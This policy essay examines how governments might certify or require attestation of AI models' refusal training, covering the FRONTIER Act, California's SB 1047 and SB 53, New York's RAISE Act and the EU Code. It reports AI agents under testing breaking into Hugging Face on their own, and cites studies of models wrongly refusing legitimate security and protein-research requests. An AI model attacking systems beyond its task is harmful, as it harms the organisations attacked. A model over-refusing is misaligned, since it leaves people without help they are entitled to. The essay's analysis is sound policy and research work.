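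A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods current, and would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make, so it would have good reason to put its doubts in writing.

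The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Like the AEGIS draft, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It covers incidents in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without human oversight or escapes control.

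This standard is lenient if read literally. Suppose a model would produce $20 billion in benefits a year and have a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model would pass on a simple calculation, although few people would accept that risk. The Under Secretary could tighten the requirements by regulation, but the bill doesn't set a required refusal rate. An IVO would probably test refusals, because help with weapons is one of the listed dangers. But, as under Anthropic's framework, other safeguards could make up for weak refusals.

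The definition of catastrophic risk helps with one difficulty in testing refusal because it excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. An IVO could therefore disregard cases where a model reveals what a public textbook explains, and concentrate on help that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

The bill also addresses durability more directly than Anthropic's framework. The IVO would report at least every six months, and would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information or a material change had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. A jailbreak discovered in March could invalidate a finding made in January. However, the seven days start only once the IVO makes that determination, and a slow IVO could take weeks to make it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment after a substantial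 modification, which can include letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights.

### From a certifier's warning to an emergency order

An IVO could not stop a release itself. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use through a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

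A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. The developer could demand a quick hearing at the Commerce Department, but it could not go to court until the order was final, except to raise constitutional claims. The AEGIS draft would instead require the department to win before a judge first.

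The Secretary, who works for the president, would thus have a great deal of power. To limit that power, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some political interference, but an official who gave another reason, such as export control, might still avoid the procedure.

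The larger gap concerns weaknesses that are serious but don't pose an imminent risk of catastrophe. An IVO might find that a model no longer reliably refused requests about biological weapons, and recommend more training. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to judge whether it was adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or withholding these reports. But it leaves later regulations to establish when a developer must correct a weakness, and until then a developer could meet every deadline and fix very little.

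*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps earlier.

Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 respond to this criticism by adding corrective orders. They would also have the government assign IVOs to developers and would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had published a section-by-section outline but no revised bill text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Her party will control the House from January, but the bill may lose some of the bipartisan support it began with.

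### California and Illinois

The first version of California's SB 813 included Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the bill gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the state attorney general had certified it. By January 2026, the bill had become a proposal for a state commission on AI standards and IVOs. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two levels of standard in that version, a minimum level for compliance with California law and an advanced level for systems that substantially exceeded it.

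Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's legislation tracker (*SB 813*, 2026). The law sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An auditor's place on the registry would not certify any model. California laws signed in 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date.

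*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as the first state framework of its kind. But an assessment of legal compliance checks only what the law requires. California's frontier law is about transparency, so a developer could comply fully while its model's refusals remained weak.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office confirmed her July bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) under federal law. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and outside auditing, which explicitly includes certification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*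 objects to this restriction and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblowers matter to certification because an employee may be the only person who knows that a developer gave its certifier incomplete training records.

Trahan's revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, which protects states that want stricter audits. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which law was "more protective". The answer is not obvious when, for example, one law requires more frequent audits and another gives auditors deeper access.

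### Who pays the certifier, and who chooses it

Under the July bill, a developer would choose which IVO to hire. One IVO might attack a model for two months before reporting, while another might spend a week and charge less. If both reports satisfied the law, the developer would have reason to choose the second, and the first might have to lower its standards to stay in business.

| | Ball's design | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
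|---|---|---|
| Developer's reason to take part | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Certifier's reason to be strict | It needs to keep its government authorisation | It needs to keep its licence |
| Certifier's reason to be lenient | It competes for developers' business | It competes for developers' business |
| Party that gains legal protection | The developer | The certifier |

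Private certifiers could fail as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

There is also experimental evidence that the arrangement matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

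This supports Trahan's plan to have the government assign IVOs, though the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much assignment alone would achieve. A second inspector could also check the first by measuring the same chimney again, whereas two competent testers may disagree about whether a model's answer gives too much away. Assignment also carries a political risk, because an administration could send its harshest assessor to a company it disliked unless it assigned assessors at random or by a fixed rotation.

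The July bill relies on other protections. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the Gujarat researchers arranged repeat readings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent. The bill explicitly forbids payment that depends on the result for the second tier's compliance audits but not for IVOs, whose financial rules it leaves to the Under Secretary.

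The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for this protection, because one disaster could bankrupt a small assessor and few firms would enter the market facing that risk. But victims of a catastrophe could not hold a merely careless IVO liable. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and under this bill that accountability would depend heavily on the threat of losing a licence.

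That threat works poorly if the government waits for a disaster. Suppose lenient assessment raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% a year. The lenient IVO would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. Its record would look almost as good as a careful rival's. Repeat testing would reveal the difference much sooner, so the government would need enough skilled staff to commission the tests and understand the results.

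In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different structure, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join it, so they cannot choose a more lenient regulator. An AI body built the same way would prevent certifiers from competing on leniency, but the industry would still pay for it and might gain influence over its rules. It would also remove the competition between methods that Ball and Fathom consider an advantage.

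### Expertise and the depth of an assessment

Two certifiers could both use the word "verified" after doing very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, addresses this with a scale of four assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues describe in their paper on frontier auditing. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification built to withstand deception by the audited company. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

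A scale like this would make certificates more transparent, because a certificate of refusal training could state whether the assessor had only tested the model's answers or had also examined the records behind them. But the levels measure how much confidence an assessment deserves, so a high level would not mean that the model was safe. A thorough audit could receive a high level even if it found that the model's refusals were poor.

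According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions, but wanted improvements. The duty to retain an IVO would take effect only if the government found a competent one to license. The largest developers would then have to retain one within a year of the first licence going to an IVO able to take on the work, or within 90 days of reaching the size threshold, whichever is later.

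Private certifiers would reduce the number of experts the government had to employ, but it would still need some of the best. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether every element of an applicant's plan was adequate, which is difficult without knowing how to examine a frontier model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's office.

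Scientific methods are also in short supply. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, argues that these requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Licensing more assessors would not solve this, although competition between them might help to produce better methods.

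### No decision before release

Sexton notes that the licensing approach does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Under the July bill, for example, a developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it is deployed, but does not have to wait for an IVO's approval. A model could therefore reach the public between two six-monthly assessments. The outside evaluators OpenAI has proposed would also have no power to block a model.

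Supporters can reasonably reply that an IVO would have continuing access to the developer and could warn of danger while a model was still in training, and that the Secretary's emergency powers cover development as well as release. It would also be odd to let a private company, perhaps paid by the developer, decide what the public may use. Under the bill, the private body supplies the technical finding and a public official takes responsibility for acting on it.

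This reply works better for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for an open-weight one. An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. It would not apply to strangers who had already downloaded a copy.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that private testers could replace government review even with more time, because he thinks they lack the capacity and security clearances. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before deployment, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's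 recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A power to block release could also be based on private examinations, as in one version of Sexton's approval plan.

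## The case for developers attesting to their own safeguards

Any outside examiner starts out knowing much less about a model than its developer does. The developer's staff chose the training data, wrote the refusal policy, and can watch how users try to get around the refusals. Supporters of attestation conclude that developers should publicly describe their own safeguards and face legal penalties for lying.

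Supporters of self-attestation also doubt that anyone can write a good official standard yet. A refusal test written into law in 2024 would probably have counted flat refusals, and a year later OpenAI moved away from training its models to refuse that way. A duty to describe methods truthfully does not go out of date so quickly, because the description changes with the methods. It also causes almost no delay, since a developer can publish its statement on release day without waiting for approval.

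Financial reporting provides a precedent for developers attesting to their own safeguards. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Signing makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. But their companies follow detailed accounting rules, and outside auditors check the figures. A developer attesting to its refusal training has no comparable rules to follow, and usually no auditor.

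### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would send its determination, with reasons, to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The bill called this a certification, but it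 was an attestation, because the developer made it about its own model.

Refusal training could not have qualified a model for this determination. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and the bill's definition of later modifications included removing safeguards. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but always refused to do so would therefore have failed. Because the draft's standard was what the model could do without its refusals, it did not matter whether refusal training persisted. Few leading developers could honestly sign such a statement about cyberattacks today, given the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found.

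A developer that could not sign could still train and release its model, but it would have to meet further requirements, including protecting the weights from theft, being able to shut the model down, following a written safety protocol and testing the model after training. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have to certify each year that it had complied.

The threat of perjury caused an uproar. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* that the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for simple failures. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also describes a rule protecting developers who made good-faith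 errors, provided they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But the critics had a point about the timing, because under the bill, an executive would have had to swear to the limits of a model that did not exist yet, and developers are often surprised by what their finished models can do.

The legislature gradually weakened the sworn determination. By June 2024 it had become a "limited duty exemption". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes amendments that would remove the exemption altogether. All developers of covered models would then have to assess their models, adopt reasonable safeguards and certify their compliance every year. From 2028 they would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

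In August Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that developers would instead send statements of compliance to the state attorney general, and civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, presents these changes as clarifications, but together they made the developer's duty considerably lighter.

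The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), suited refusal training better than the first draft in one respect, because it let a developer take safeguards into account when testing a model, so refusals would count in its favour. But the developer also had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks from modifications made after training. Someone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model took on no duties under the bill, so the original developer had to consider what cheap fine-tuning might do. An open-weight developer could not have relied on refusals that someone else could remove for a few hundred dollars.

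Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He did not mention signed statements, so we can learn little from his veto about whether attestation would work.

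### California and New York punish false statements

Exactly a year later Newsom approved a replacement, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It still defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, despite his complaint about size, but it requires much less of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes a July draft, which relied on transparency and set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The final law, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't set any either.

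A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a "frontier AI framework". According to the law firm ZwillGen, this explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models and how it handles cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which can be part of an ordinary system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the report must include the results of the risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. The developer also sends the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, roughly every three months.

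California's SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it has followed its framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely but carelessly believed its model would refuse dangerous requests could still be liable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million.

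The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires a framework, a transparency report and regular summaries of internal risks. To operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first false statement and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties were ten times higher before the legislature amended the act in March 2026.

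Neither law mentions refusal, but both could apply to it by holding a developer to the specific statements it chose to make. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to fine-tune the model before each release to test whether its refusals on biological weapons survive. If the developer skips the test, it has broken its own framework, which both laws require it to follow. If it runs the test, finds that the refusals do not survive, and then publishes a claim that they are durable, it has made a false statement.

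A cautious company has a reason to promise less in its framework, because a promise of "appropriate mitigations" is much harder to break than a promise to run a test. A New York developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer honestly reports that its model's refusals withstood every attack it tried, it has not lied even if somebody later finds a universal jailbreak.

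Prosecutors would also have to discover the lie. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although New York makes them keep the full text for five years. Detection therefore depends heavily on SB 53's protection for employees who report a violation to the attorney general.

### Europe's requirement that mitigations withstand attack

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than either state law to requiring that safeguards last. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The mitigations it lists include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests.

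Under the measure, signatories should take account of how they release and distribute the model, so refusals that are robust enough for a model on its developer's servers may not be robust enough for an open-weight one. An appendix on evaluation also includes the questions of how far people can circumvent the mitigations and how likely the mitigations are to change in effectiveness. A regulator could start from these questions when asking about persistence.

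However, the Code does not define "sufficiently robust". It doesn't specify how much effort test attacks should involve, so one company might test its model against a week of expert fine-tuning and another against an afternoon of it. Like the American proposals, the Code also lets a developer make up for weak refusals with other safeguards. Each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it has to justify them.

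The developer explains its reasoning in a model report, which it gives to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer must justify releasing the model, and it must update the report if that justification no longer holds. This is still attestation because the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. But the Office sees more than the public does, and its expert staff can ask for missing information.

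Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The EU's AI Act is binding. It requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company that does not follow the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate models itself, demand better mitigations, and restrict or recall models. It can fine a company for giving a false answer to a formal request for information as well. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

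| Rules | What the developer states | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, risk assessments for each new model, and assessments of internal use | The public, except that assessments of internal use go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus its ownership and contacts | The public and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
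| EU Code and AI Act | Its safety framework and a report justifying each model's release | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Voluntary promises

These laws grew out of documents developers were already writing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. A typical framework defines a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before it releases a model that reaches that level. According to the legislative findings in the RAISE Act, the major developers have made such frameworks standard practice, but not all of them disclose enough.

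A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders could see and criticise it, but this publicity did not prevent the change. Anthropic made it because of the kind of competition that supporters of government approval worry about.

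Federal policy has mostly added voluntary commitments. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left developers' cooperation voluntary. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with him at the White House. According to AP, the accord left open the possibility of future regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

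A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial claims, so a developer that advertised audited, durable refusals without having either the audit or the durability would be taking a legal risk. Developers that make no claims avoid this risk.

### Honest statements about inadequate safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to this whole approach. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or bypassed its own commitments over the past two years. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and to check developers against them until a private assurance market develops.

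The objection is right about California and New York. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model that refuses only 60% of requests for help with biological weapons. If the developer tests the model, accurately reports a rate of 62% and releases it, it has complied with both laws. Supporters of attestation would reply that no developer would dare to publish such a low figure, and that customers and insurers would avoid one that did. That may be true, but a developer with poor results would probably write a vague sentence about robust safeguards instead, which is much less likely to drive customers and insurers away.

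An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill would have required developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk. It would also have required an annual independent audit. The final act contains none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint is reasonable, since the word "appropriate" would have left developers unsure what they had to do. But the legislature could have fixed the vagueness by defining the obligation instead of removing it.

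ARI's claim is too strong if it includes Europe. Developers there have a duty to mitigate systemic risk. Under the Code, this means their mitigations must be sufficiently robust, which is a standard of adequacy even if nobody has yet quantified it. American developers also remain subject to ordinary negligence law, which lets a victim argue after a disaster that the safeguards were too weak, though that would be of little help after a pandemic.

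In September 2026, American senators discussed a duty of care that would have answered much of ARI's objection. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test companies' products. The developer would still make the first statement about its safeguards, but officials could check whether it was true and whether the safeguards were good enough.

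Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose another month of refusal training would cost $5 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so a careful developer would do the training. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving would be $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody can currently measure the effect of refusal training precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

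In practice, the secretary would probably compare a developer with its rivals. That would expose a company whose refusals were much weaker than everyone else's, but it would work badly if the same easy attack defeated every developer's refusals. Courts can find an entire industry careless, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when most tugboat owners had not fitted radios that would have warned them of a storm. But radios were cheap and known to work. To call the industry's refusal training inadequate, an official would similarly need to point to a better method that developers could have used.

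Even if Congress revives the idea, Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

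## The case against certifying refusal

Some critics doubt that a model's refusals are worth certifying, whether through government approval, private certifiers or signed statements by developers. They argue that a model cannot tell good uses from bad ones, that certification would shield the largest companies from competition, and that a determined attacker would use an uncertified model.

### One answer, two uses

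Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the first argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, can look exactly like ordinary office mail about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input or output. So a developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

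Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask about general laboratory work, as ordinary bioengineers do, so a model that could never help such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but that would not solve this problem, because the attacker never has to ask for anything that looks forbidden.

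In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard of the research lab Answer.AI compares a model to pen and paper, which can help someone design a cancer drug or a weapon. He distinguishes releasing a model (giving other people its weights and code) from deploying it (building a working system around it). He would regulate only deployment, because a system can include monitoring and human oversight, and testers can see how it behaves in practice. He was criticising California's SB 1047, and later learned that its definitions were meant to cover systems, as he wanted.

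If these critics are right, a certificate of refusal training describes the wrong thing and could also do harm. If a certifier penalised dangerous answers but ignored refusals of legitimate requests from researchers, developers could pass easily by making their models refuse more.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also accept models refusing to produce any nude images, even though a model cannot determine which ones the subject has agreed to, because people would lose far less than if models refused to write any emails.

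That argument is about costs, and it can also justify refusing some questions about weapons. If one in a million people who ask for a particular piece of advice about a pathogen would use it to do $100 billion of harm that they could not otherwise have done, each answer has an expected cost of $100,000, far more than most researchers would gain from it. If one in a thousand requests for a business email leads to a $500 fraud, the expected cost is 50 cents, and refusing would be absurd. Refusal therefore makes sense for a narrow range of content, and a certifier could limit a certificate to that range.

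Newer evidence also weakens the essay's biology example. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Since then, OpenAI's o3 has outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to a result cited in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). A high score does not prove that a novice could grow a virus with the model's help, but it makes it harder to argue that the model helps no more than a search engine would.

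Developers have also begun to supply some of the missing context. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to flagged accounts, and Anthropic applies looser limits to vetted organisations. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, from "downstream" safety in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on specified roads. A certificate that named the users and safeguards it applied to would cover some of both kinds of safety.

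### How often models refuse legitimate work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran the attack from start to finish, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To work out what the agents had done, the company's staff submitted large volumes of real attack commands to leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, as The Stack reported, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". "Guardrails" may mean classifiers, which a certificate of refusal training would not cover, but in either case the staff had to use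 a different model.

For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students made while defending live networks in an American cybersecurity competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those for help with hardening a system (closing its weak points) and 34.3% of those for help with analysing malware.

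Explaining that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those explanations and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

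These figures are a poor guide to current products. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals.

Weidener and colleagues tested newer models in May 2026. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set repeated the same task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates combine all three kinds of target, so they do not measure wrongful refusal alone.

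To see whether models refused the right prompts, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's $J$, which here amounts to the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the rate on harmless ones:

$$J = R_{\text{risky}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

$J$ is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses 95% of both scores 0, while one that refuses 80% of the risky prompts and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.75. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than its predecessors', but it was no better at catching risky prompts, which implies that it refused more harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's refusals mainly to screening outside the model, because 99.8% of them carried the same reason code.

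Not all of the "risky" prompts warrant refusal, however. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which somebody developing an antidote might want. A model can therefore raise its $J$ by refusing to help with legitimate medical research. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise the problem, since a model cannot tell from the wording of the request what the protein is for.

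Certifiers can address wrongful refusals by counting them as failures, as China does with its 5% cap. The large differences between models on identical prompts also suggest that developers can get better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Wrongful refusal is a strong objection to a certificate that rewards refusals alone, but a much weaker one if the certificate also counts wrongful refusals as errors and has working scientists decide which requests are legitimate.

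### Costs for newcomers and open-weight developers

Economists have long suspected that established companies welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies that suspicion to AI. He was responding to reports in May 2026 that the Trump administration might require approval of new models. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to comply much more easily than a start-up could, and that developers forced to standardise their products would have fewer ways to compete.

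Lyons also doubts that approval would work. A drug has fixed chemistry and risks that trials can measure, but a model faces an almost unlimited range of requests. He argues that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, an official finding that a model is safe would create a false sense of security. This is a good argument against certifying that a model is "safe", but a weaker one against a narrower certificate, such as one stating how often a model gave dangerous answers during a month of expert attacks.

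The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, criticised the first draft of SB 1047 in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, published in February 2024. ITIF objected to the nine further requirements that the draft placed on developers who could not make its sworn safety determination. One was to be able to shut down every copy and derivative of the model, which no open-weight developer can do. Another was to follow all relevant guidance from federal, state and private standards bodies, along with industry best practice. ITIF warned that companies might leave California, and preferred a single set of national standards.

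Neither Lyons nor ITIF estimates what compliance would cost. If an assessment cost $20 million a year, a company that spent $10 billion on AI over three years would spend 0.6% of that budget on assessments, while a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue.

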